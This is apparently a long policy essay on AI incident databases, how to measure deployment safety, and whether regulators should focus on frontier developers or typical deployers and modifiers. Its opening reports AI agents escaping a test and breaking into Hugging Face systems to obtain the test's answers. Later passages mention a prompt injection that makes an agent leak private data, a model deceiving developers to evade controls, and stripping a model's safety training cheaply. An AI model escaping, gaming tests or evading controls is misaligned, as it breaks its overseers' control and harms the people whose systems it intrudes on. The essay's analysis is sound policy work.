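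Openness can also help defenders during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after the guardrails on American models interfered. Weak refusals, which count against a model in a safety test, were useful here, although a closed developer could provide a similar benefit by giving trusted security teams a less restricted version.

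Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks developers shouldn't openly release models with dangerous abilities. Papadatos's argument is stronger when applied to the most capable hacking models, because defenders can get help from closed models and a released model can't be recalled. It is much weaker for the small models on most self-hosted machines, which offer attackers little new and give researchers most of what they need to study how safeguards fail.

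## Reading the incident data

Gray Swan's tests measure how often models cheat in invented scenarios, while incident records cover events in real use where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If typical deployments do more harm than well-run ones, the difference should appear in these records. So far the records can't show whether it exists, because they rarely include how careful a deployer was or how much it used AI, and most incidents are probably never recorded.

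### How two databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to accept a specific event if someone suffered harm or nearly did, and if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

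A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors record a case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule keeps the list focused on harm, but it leaves out most of the evidence that safeguards work. A deployer whose automatic safeguards stopped a thousand dangerous actions would have the same empty record as one whose AI never attempted any.

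The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could have (hazards), then group similar events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same event is likely to become a separate entry.

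Both databases include allegations. For example, the OECD's monitor counted a lawsuit over Google's Gemini in schools as an incident, and the explanation published with the entry refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The monitor therefore finds almost as many incidents in a month as the database's editors accept in a year. Some of the difference comes from the monitor's broader coverage in many languages, and some probably comes from duplicates and weak cases.

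*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection. Screening the OECD's entries and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations using AI rose by only 13%, from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. Together, these figures suggest that incidents per organisation using AI rose by about 38% (1.554 ÷ 1.128 = 1.38).

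That calculation is misleading because neither figure measures how much organisations use AI. A company that tried a chatbot with ten employees in 2024 and gave it to a million customers in 2025 counts once in each year. If the average organisation doubled its use of AI, the number of recorded incidents per use fell by about 31%. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how many journalists write about AI and how many reports the editors have time to process.

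Aviation has a better measure. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970 when adjusted for passenger miles. The equivalent for a customer-service chatbot might be conversations, and for a hospital tool it might be the number of patients whose risk it has assessed. A researcher would also need to define an incident the same way for everyone, separate serious harms from minor ones, and estimate how many incidents go unrecorded:

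Actual rate = recorded incidents ÷ (amount of use × share of incidents recorded)

Suppose careful and typical deployers of similar chatbots have these records:

| | Careful deployers | Typical deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 15 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 80% | 20% |
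| Actual incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The careful deployers have more recorded incidents, but their actual incident rate is one-fifteenth of the typical deployers' rate. With other numbers, the typical deployers could be safer. Companies can easily count conversations. To estimate the share of incidents recorded, researchers could read a random sample of conversations from each group and check how many of the harmful incidents they find are already in the records.

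No public database contains this information for AI in general. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

### Finding the missing safeguard

To calculate a rate for each group, researchers must also decide which group each incident belongs to. They should name the developer, anyone who modified the model, the deployer and the user, then ask which safeguard under each one's control would have prevented the harm.

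There may be several ways to prevent the same incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a prompt injection that causes an agent to send a user's private information to a stranger. Better screening of the agent's input might have stopped it, as might blocking websites known to contain malicious text. The developer may control the screening while the deployer controls which websites the agent can visit.

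Grok, xAI's chatbot, is an example of a developer's own product. In July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, it produced antisemitic language and praised Hitler when users prompted it. xAI built the model, made the update and ran the product, so the only other people involved were the users. According to Stanford HAI, xAI treated the incident as a failure of its content controls, while critics said that its decision to weaken the guardrails made the harm predictable. On either account, xAI was responsible for the missing safeguard. It would probably have found the problem if it had given the old and new versions the same provocative prompts before release.

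This incident is weak evidence about best practice, though, because xAI has one of the lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. xAI is still a frontier developer, so sorting incidents into "frontier developers" and "everyone else" would put Grok's behaviour in the group meant to represent best practice.

One example of a third-party deployment is a hospital tool meant to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the tool made significantly more errors in the hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

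The hospital was the deployer, its doctors were the users, and anyone who had tailored the model would have been a modifier. The developer could have tested the tool in more hospitals before advertising its accuracy, and the hospital could have tried it on past patients before relying on it. Either check might have prevented the problem, so a researcher should record both as missing. The spokesperson's reply doesn't excuse the developer, because a hospital that believes the advertised error rate has little reason to adjust the model.

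Atherton and McGregor mention a simpler case, an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. A better model might have made fewer errors, but a lawyer who checked the motion properly could have caught them whichever model the firm used.

### Studies that sort incidents by cause

Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of them. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4%, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. At least one of 16 big technology companies was a developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents. Third-party deployers are therefore far from the only source of recorded harm, but we can't tell from these shares who causes more harm per use.

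Sources also define "deployer" differently. The AI Incident Database applies the word to anyone who intentionally uses a system in the real world, including scammers. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, which doesn't treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer. In an incident where hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, but Allmendinger and colleagues don't call the hackers deployers.

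Two other studies seem to disagree about who is usually at fault. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They could assign more than one cause to each:

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% |
| Development and testing | 118 | 24% |
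| Design, including the choice of training data | 112 | 22% |
| Release, such as poor documentation | 9 | 2% |

By contrast, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) examined 179 workplace incidents and blamed developers for 73.6% of the cases in which an AI system was badly matched to a task. It blamed the developer if the system's design differed from what workers would have preferred. This test is broad, since a deployer that buys an unsuitable product is also partly responsible.

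Malicious use accounts for 198 of the incidents in the 60%, mostly people making deepfakes to deceive, defraud or humiliate others, so the figure is not evidence that deployers are careless. The category closest to a deployer's missing human review is "improper use", in which someone uses AI for professional work without checking the output properly, and it has only 23 incidents, or 5% of the total. For many of the deepfakes, the person who modified the model may be best placed to add a safeguard. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, its maker had built it on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

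Allmendinger and colleagues classified 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents as misuse or the work of malicious actors. Of those, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer, so there is no company to examine.

Coders agree less about causes than about other facts. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to identify the provider and deployer in each incident. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across three runs, kappa was 0.86–0.92 for providers but 0.66–0.84 for deployers. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes. However, the main model also agreed with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels.

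The deployers are thus the harder group to identify, and they matter most for measuring typical practice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, had a similar problem. Its coders reached acceptable agreement on what harm had occurred but only moderate agreement on what had failed, so it treats its findings about failures as provisional. Li and colleagues' two coders settled every disagreement by discussion. When reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case, which makes the harms look more certain than they were.

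### The incidents that nobody records

Famous companies attract incident reports. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. That figure exaggerates their share because it excludes companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI and most small firms. The same incidents make up about 16% of all 9,001 incidents. These five companies could have high counts because they are careless, because billions of people use their products, or because journalists watch them closely.

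The interests of a few people also affect what gets recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by its sound. They note that a small team of the database's editors had submitted many of the reports. Journalists' interests change too. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a growing share and others a shrinking one. A theme's share may fall because the harm has become rarer or because reporters have lost interest in it.

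Small deployers' failures mostly go unseen. If a shop's chatbot misquotes a price, the owner probably gives a refund and nobody writes about it. The airline's mistake about bereavement fares became famous because the customer sued. Private use is even harder to see. Li and colleagues point out that people who use AI at work or university without permission have a reason to hide it. If the lawyer with a model on an office computer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, the editors wouldn't count the error as an incident even if they heard about it.

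Careful deployers may also find more of their own incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Suppose two otherwise identical services each have 100 incidents, but only one has automated monitors. That service might record all 100, while the other might record as few as 38, although people would probably notice some of the rest eventually. The monitored service would then look more than twice as dangerous.

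This problem mainly affects companies' internal records and survey answers. It affects databases built from news less, because companies rarely publicise what they find. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents with matching securities filings.

Some of these biases make typical deployers look safer than they are and others make them look more dangerous, but a researcher can't assume they cancel out. A random sample of deployers would avoid the bias towards famous companies, even if it missed some incidents.

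### Asking organisations about their own incidents

In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. This suggests that the public databases miss many incidents. If 8% of just 4,600 organisations had one incident each, that would be 368 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025. Respondents may have counted events too minor for the database's editors to include, but far more than 4,600 organisations use AI.

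The true share could also be higher than 8%. Another 3% of respondents in 2024 and 5% in 2025 didn't know whether their organisation had had an incident, and organisations without good monitoring may have answered "no" by mistake.

The share stayed at 8% even though more organisations had adopted responsible AI policies. The new policies may have had little effect, or they may have prevented incidents that growing use would otherwise have caused. They may also have helped organisations notice more incidents. The share of respondents who credited their policies with reducing incidents rose from 17% to 25%, but the survey had no comparison group to test that belief.

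Organisations that reported incidents had an average of a little over four in both years, using the middle of each range and counting "ten or more" as 12. The share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%.

Organisations became less satisfied with how they handled incidents:

| Rating of own response | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
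| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |

If only the organisations with incidents answered this question, roughly 60 responded in the first survey and 40 in the second. With so few respondents, chance could explain the ten-point fall in "excellent" ratings, but it is less likely to explain the fall in "excellent" and "good" ratings combined, from 67% to 42%.

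Lower ratings don't necessarily mean worse responses. A company that has just written its first incident plan may rate itself lower because it now realises how badly it handled earlier problems. A more useful survey would ask how long each incident lasted, how many people it affected and how it was discovered, for example through the organisation's own monitoring or a customer's complaint. The answers would be easier to check than a rating.

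### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act has a broad list of "serious incidents":

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for incidents affecting infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other incidents. Near misses don't have to be reported. The reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

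California's SB 53 covers frontier developers and a narrower set of events. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm occurs, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

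These laws will produce little information about typical deployers. None of them would require a report of the airline's $812 mistake or of most errors by a shop's chatbot. But frontier developers have to report some events that outsiders would never have discovered. Adding those reports to the existing databases will make frontier developers look worse relative to everyone else, even if nothing has changed.

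Outsiders may not see all the reports, either. Providers report to the authorities under the EU's AI Act, not to the public, so researchers will depend on what the authorities choose to release.

US securities law offers some evidence of what a public disclosure duty produces, because it requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that could affect the value of their shares. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before or after each of the 1,901 incidents. In half of the cases, the companies hadn't disclosed it at either point. In only 23 cases, a company later revised its description of the risk to mention the product, technology or harm involved. The companies didn't necessarily break the law, because an incident can hurt someone badly without mattering much to investors.

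Companies that only deployed a system disclosed the least. They had warned of the relevant type of risk before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system. Tesla probably explains part of the difference, because it supplies driver-assistance software that its customers operate and had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents.

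## Deciding whether to raise the average or advance the frontier

A government needs to know more than the size of the practice gap to decide where to act. Suppose well-run chatbots fail in 0.1% of sessions and all others fail in 2%. The gap is 1.9 percentage points whether the well-run chatbots handle a tenth of all sessions or nine-tenths, but the best way to prevent harm differs between the two cases. The best way also depends on how different organisations' efforts combine, because a safeguard at one company may protect everybody or only that company's customers.

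### Three ways protection can combine

Safety from AI is partly a public good, meaning everyone can benefit from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) points out that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. Companies may therefore spend too little, or free-ride on what others spend.

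Who should do more depends on how the individual efforts add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), distinguishes three cases, following earlier work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and illustrates them with the walls of a city:

- Total effort: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the work of all the builders added together.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and only its lowest point matters.
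- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

If three builders put in 9, 5 and 1 units of work, an extra unit has a different effect in each case:

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at the start | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| The best builder goes from 9 to 10 | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| The worst builder goes from 1 to 2 | 16 | 2 | 9 |

The number of everyday errors depends mostly on total effort. If an airline halves its chatbot's mistakes about refunds, the total across all airlines falls by the number of mistakes it prevented, whatever the others do. But the airline can't free-ride like Varian's builders, because other airlines' checks don't protect its customers. It may still do too little, since customers who lose money often don't complain.

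The leak of a dangerous ability is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose nine companies each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Eight of them have a 1% chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, and the ninth has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.8 = 26%

Halving the risk of theft at all eight careful companies lowers the overall risk to 23%, while halving it at the one careless company lowers the overall risk to 17%. The difference would be bigger if thieves looked for the easiest target.

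Adding more companies makes this kind of problem worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful mistake becomes more likely as the number of well-meaning but uncoordinated groups grows. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%.

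In Varian's model, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, because the extra effort is wasted. This may be partly why Anthropic and OpenAI made some of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do.

Finding a new safeguard is a best-shot problem, meaning that the result depends on the best single effort rather than the sum of all efforts. If one laboratory invents a good filter and publishes it, everyone can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international research project on this basis, which would have exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, and would publish its safety findings for all countries to use.

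A published safeguard doesn't protect anyone until people use it. Suppose all deployments are equally risky, and a fifth of them use a filter that stops 90% of harmful outputs. The filter then prevents 18% of the harm. The adoption gap matters much more here than the innovation gap, because doubling the number of deployments that use the filter would raise this to 36%, while improving the filter to 95% would raise it only to 19%.

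The three cases also call for different rules. When total effort matters, Varian would fine the party that can reduce failures most cheaply, and set the fine at what a failure costs everyone else. For a misstated refund policy, that party is probably the airline. For a weakest-link problem, he recommends a minimum standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it. A security standard for every company that holds dangerous model weights would be one example. A best-shot problem mainly calls for funding the people most likely to succeed.

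### An example with 100,000 sessions

Suppose people have 100,000 sessions with chatbots and each failure causes one harm. A government can either halve the failures in well-run deployments or cut the failures in all other deployments by a tenth.

| | Well-run deployments handle 10% of sessions | Well-run deployments handle 90% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in well-run deployments (0.1%) | 10 | 90 |
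| Failures in other deployments (2%) | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harms prevented by halving the well-run deployments' failures | 5 | 45 |
| Harms prevented by cutting the others' failures by a tenth | 180 | 20 |

In the left-hand column, the modest improvement to ordinary deployments prevents 36 times as many harms, so it is better value unless it costs more than 36 times as much. In the right-hand column, the improvement to well-run deployments prevents more than twice as many. Both options prevent 40 harms when well-run deployments handle 80% of sessions. The government would therefore have to count users as well as organisations before choosing.

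The table assumes that improvements to the well-run deployments don't spread, but other deployments may inherit an improvement if the developer builds it into the model. Suppose the improvement halves failures in every session that has it. In the left-hand column, it would prevent more harms than the other option once the ordinary deployments inherited it in a fifth of their sessions. It would then prevent 185 harms, 5 in the well-run deployments and 180 in the ordinary ones.

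A rare and severe harm can also change the answer. Suppose only the most capable models could help someone start a pandemic, and only the well-run deployments have those models. If an ordinary failure costs $1,000 and a pandemic costs $1 trillion, the pandemic is as bad as a billion ordinary failures. The next table again assumes that the well-run deployments handle 10% of sessions, and that the measure that halves their failures also halves pandemic risk.

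| Chance that these 100,000 sessions lead to a pandemic | Expected cost of the pandemic, in ordinary failures | Harm prevented by improving well-run deployments | Harm prevented by improving the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | 180 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 55 | 180 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 505 | 180 |

The answer changes at a chance of about 1 in 2.9 million. Nobody can tell from incident records whether the actual chance is above or below that, because even at 1 in a million there would be only one pandemic in every 100 billion sessions, on average. People who agree about every measured failure rate can therefore still disagree about what the government should do.

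If open-weight models catch up within months, the assumption that only well-run deployments have the dangerous models will also stop being true then. After that, extra care by the leading developers would no longer halve the risk.

### The case for the frontier

Frontier developers are few enough to inspect, but Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. They call frontier developers a sensible place for regulators to start because these companies have the money and skill to reduce risks.

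The most severe risks tend to appear first at the frontier. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before release can add filters or keep the model to itself, but these steps do less good once another company has published the weights of a similar model. When a developer improves its hosted model, a clinic with no technical staff can benefit without doing anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that good practices spread between developers too, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

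This is an anecdote from someone whose company benefits from it, and taking an interest isn't the same as adopting a practice. Companies can also copy each other's retreats, and several have already weakened their pledges to pause. Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards, and doesn't rely on setting a good example. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for US legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

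- Frontier developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.
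- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on making future models more capable. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's behaviour.

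Although the proposal covers only frontier developers, much of it is meant to raise the standard of the worst ones. Amodei warns that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if all the others are careful. Anyone judging whether such a law is working should therefore look at the least careful company it covers, not at the gap between Anthropic and the median company.

US rules on testing and pacing also wouldn't bind developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot when they train models in China. Amodei would limit China's progress by blocking exports of chips, blocking remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). These measures might widen American companies' lead, but nobody can recall Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

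Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals. One reason to be wary of them is that a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business.

A policy aimed at catastrophes may also do little about ordinary harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier, confidential draft from Anthropic would have blocked only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A mistake like the airline's $812 one would have to happen over 1.2 million times to cost $1 billion.

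### The case for typical practice

Many of the practices that typical organisations lack already exist. For example, most of the Australian organisations that Fifth Quadrant surveyed hadn't checked their suppliers' performance claims, which they could do without any new research. Using known practices more widely would also show whether they are good enough. If thousands of deployers logged their failures and how many sessions they ran, researchers could calculate the failure rates that incident databases can't supply.

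A lot of harm also depends on where and how people use a model. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know an airline's bereavement policy or a hospital's patients, so it can't check the model's answers against them. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the airline still has to update its chatbot when the policy changes.

Modifying a model can also bypass the original developer's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using less than $200 of computing. Modification can make models more capable too. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of them helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier can therefore cheaply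 produce a model that is both more capable and less safe than the one the developer tested.

This argument doesn't extend to people who modify a model to do harm. They won't follow guidance, and they have every reason to avoid registering. Some people would therefore protect the likely targets instead, which advocates call resilience. Clem Delangue makes a version of this argument when he says that a system that stops one attack can help stop many others.

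*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) argues that most harms from open-weight models need either a distribution channel, such as a social network that spreads a deepfake, or an "attack surface", such as a company that sells made-to-order genetic material. If that company refuses a dangerous order, it doesn't matter whether the customer designed it with a closed model, an open one or none at all.

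But resilience also depends on the weakest defences. If one supplier refuses an order, the buyer can try another, and a hospital with old software remains exposed however well other hospitals protect themselves. Harris treats these defences as an addition to rules on AI developers, not a replacement.

### How much to ask of the original developer

People who want safer modified models disagree about who should do the work. Williams and colleagues make three recommendations, mainly for the UK and the EU:

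- Governments should publish voluntary guidance. It would advise modifiers to work only with models that come with technical documentation, to update that documentation, and to assess the risks if they suspect they have increased them. It would advise original developers to recommend tests for modified models and to warn modifiers whose changes look risky.
- Laws on original developers should make them consider how others might modify their models. For example, a developer could include a buffer in its safety assessment, which means assuming that someone will later make the model more capable than it is now.
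- Governments should monitor harms from modified models and be ready to regulate some modifiers directly.

They would regulate a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk hadn't become unacceptable or that it had brought the risk under control.

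The word "knowingly" is a problem because fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. A developer that runs a paired test and finds the damage would be covered, but one that never tests might not be. A warning from the original developer would help, because the developer who fine-tuned the model could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The recommendations also don't cover ordinary deployers such as the airline.

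In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) objects to making developers responsible for what others do with their models. We don't hold a carmaker liable when someone uses a car to carry a bomb. If we did, the carmaker would have to keep control of every car it sold, and people would lose many good uses along with the bad ones. Howell expects that developers would stop releasing open models for the same reason if they were held responsible for misuse.

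The carmaker comparison works well for open weights, which a developer can't control after release, but badly for an API, whose provider can see requests and block customers. Williams and colleagues would require developers to look for dangerous modifications and add safeguards where feasible, which is narrower than liability for every misuse. They concede that many possible duties would be impractical for open models and that strict rules might lead developers to ban useful modifications.

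Harris would allow open models much less freedom. He would hold developers liable for foreseeable misuse and pause new open-weight releases until removing a model's safety features cost about as much as training a similar model. He put the cost of training a highly capable model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a model whose safety features anyone can remove for $200 would fall short of that standard by a factor of at least 50,000. For the most capable models, the pause amounts to a ban on open-weight releases until someone invents a much stronger safeguard.

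Toh and Jain would instead match access to risk. Anyone could download small models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses might have to register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, with the developer or host keeping a record. Each model would go into the strictest tier required by its abilities, independence, field of use, or purpose and safety record. This seems more proportionate than one rule for all open weights, since most self-hosted models are small. However, the scheme depends on assigning the right tier before release, because nobody can move a model to a stricter tier once it has been downloaded.

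### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of frontier rules doubt that a government could enforce rules on ordinary deployers. Williams and colleagues warn that small companies that can't afford to follow the rules may ignore them or leave the market. New York City's experience with its law on hiring tools supports the doubt about enforcement, because the city had to oversee only hiring tools, not all uses of AI, and still missed many potential problems.

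The usual reply is that governments should require less and check compliance properly. A government could require a few practices from deployers in risky fields, such as medicine, and exempt low-risk businesses such as bakeries. It could also work through suppliers. If one company provides the chatbot software for a thousand shops, making that software require human approval of refunds by default would change every shop's deployment at once. Williams and colleagues leave open whether model hubs and hosting companies should have duties, but the possibility weakens the claim that only frontier developers are few enough to regulate.

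People who favour raising the average doubt that safeguards spread from leading developers on their own, since a developer's new filter doesn't reach self-hosted models. Others reply that many people use products from a few large companies, so improvements there may reach most users even if most organisations don't adopt them. Both claims could be true, and the 100,000-session example shows why the share of users matters.

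Safety research at the frontier may also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may advance a model's abilities or require an advanced model to work. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. His answer is the waiting period and the limit on the industry's pace. An international research project might avoid some of the competition, but its staff would still need access to the most capable models.

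The deepest disagreement is about severe harm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is plausible within a few years may accept thousands of refund errors if regulators have too little time to deal with both. Someone who finds the catastrophe speculative sees this as leaving identifiable people without help. Known deaths and injuries count for more than poor guesses, but the lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence about models more capable than any before them.

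The best-supported view is that advancing the frontier and raising the average mostly address different risks. Better frontier practice is the main defence against new and dangerous abilities, and better typical practice is the main defence against mistakes that depend on the setting. Blomquist and colleagues similarly want broad cooperation on safety that still holds the leading developers responsible. They note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began as responses to local or national problems, and that measures against local risks can also reduce global ones.

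Governments still have limited money and staff, so they have to decide which policy gets the next inspector. Several measurements could shift that decision:

| Measurement | Result that favours the frontier | Result that favours typical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions that inherit a new safeguard, and the fall in failures there | Most sessions inherit it, and failures fall sharply | Few sessions inherit it, or failures barely fall |
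| Serious incidents that a deployer's own check would have prevented | A small share | A large share |
| Serious harms traced to modified models | Few, even after a proper search | Many, despite duties on the original developers |
| Failures after a random group of deployers adopts a basic practice | No clear change compared with the others | A clear fall |
| Help that a new model gives people attempting a dangerous task | Much more than they could get from open-weight models | No more than they could get from open-weight models |

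Even if a new model gives people no more help than open-weight models do, the danger may still be serious, because the dangerous ability may have already spread. In that case, protecting the targets would do more good than adding another filter to the new model.

Williams and colleagues treat harms from modified models as a test of their own position. If enough of these harms occurred despite guidance and duties on the original developers, that would strengthen the case for regulating modifiers directly. But a low count would be weak evidence while harms are so hard to trace to a modification. Investigators would have to start recording which model someone used, and whether anyone had modified it, before the count could be persuasive.

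The experiment with deployers could start sooner. Researchers could recruit 200 businesses with similar customer-service chatbots and pick 100 at random to check a sample of answers against company policy every week. After three months, people who didn't know which businesses had done the checks could read the same number of conversations from each and count the errors. If failures fell from 2% to 1.8%, that would be the one-tenth improvement in the example, and the researchers would also know how many hours of work it took. Detecting such a small change reliably would require reading at least 70,000 conversations from each group, and probably more because errors cluster within businesses. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would require only a few thousand.

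## Rules and tools that reach deployers and modifiers

Most AI safety rules in force in December 2026 apply to frontier developers. Few apply to people who modify models, and the main laws for deployers in the EU and Colorado don't take effect until 2027 or later. Until then, much of the pressure on an ordinary deployer comes from older laws, suppliers, customers and courts.

### Frontier developers

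California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally.

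Each developer sets its own danger thresholds, so a company with low standards can comply fully. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because breaking one is now illegal. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement should at least reduce the unannounced changes that Zhu found.

SB 53's opening section acknowledges that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of a framework doesn't show that the law worked. The Future of Life Institute found new or fuller frameworks at five leading developers by summer 2026. This may be partly due to SB 53, but the same companies also faced new European rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. It says California still has to settle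 which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

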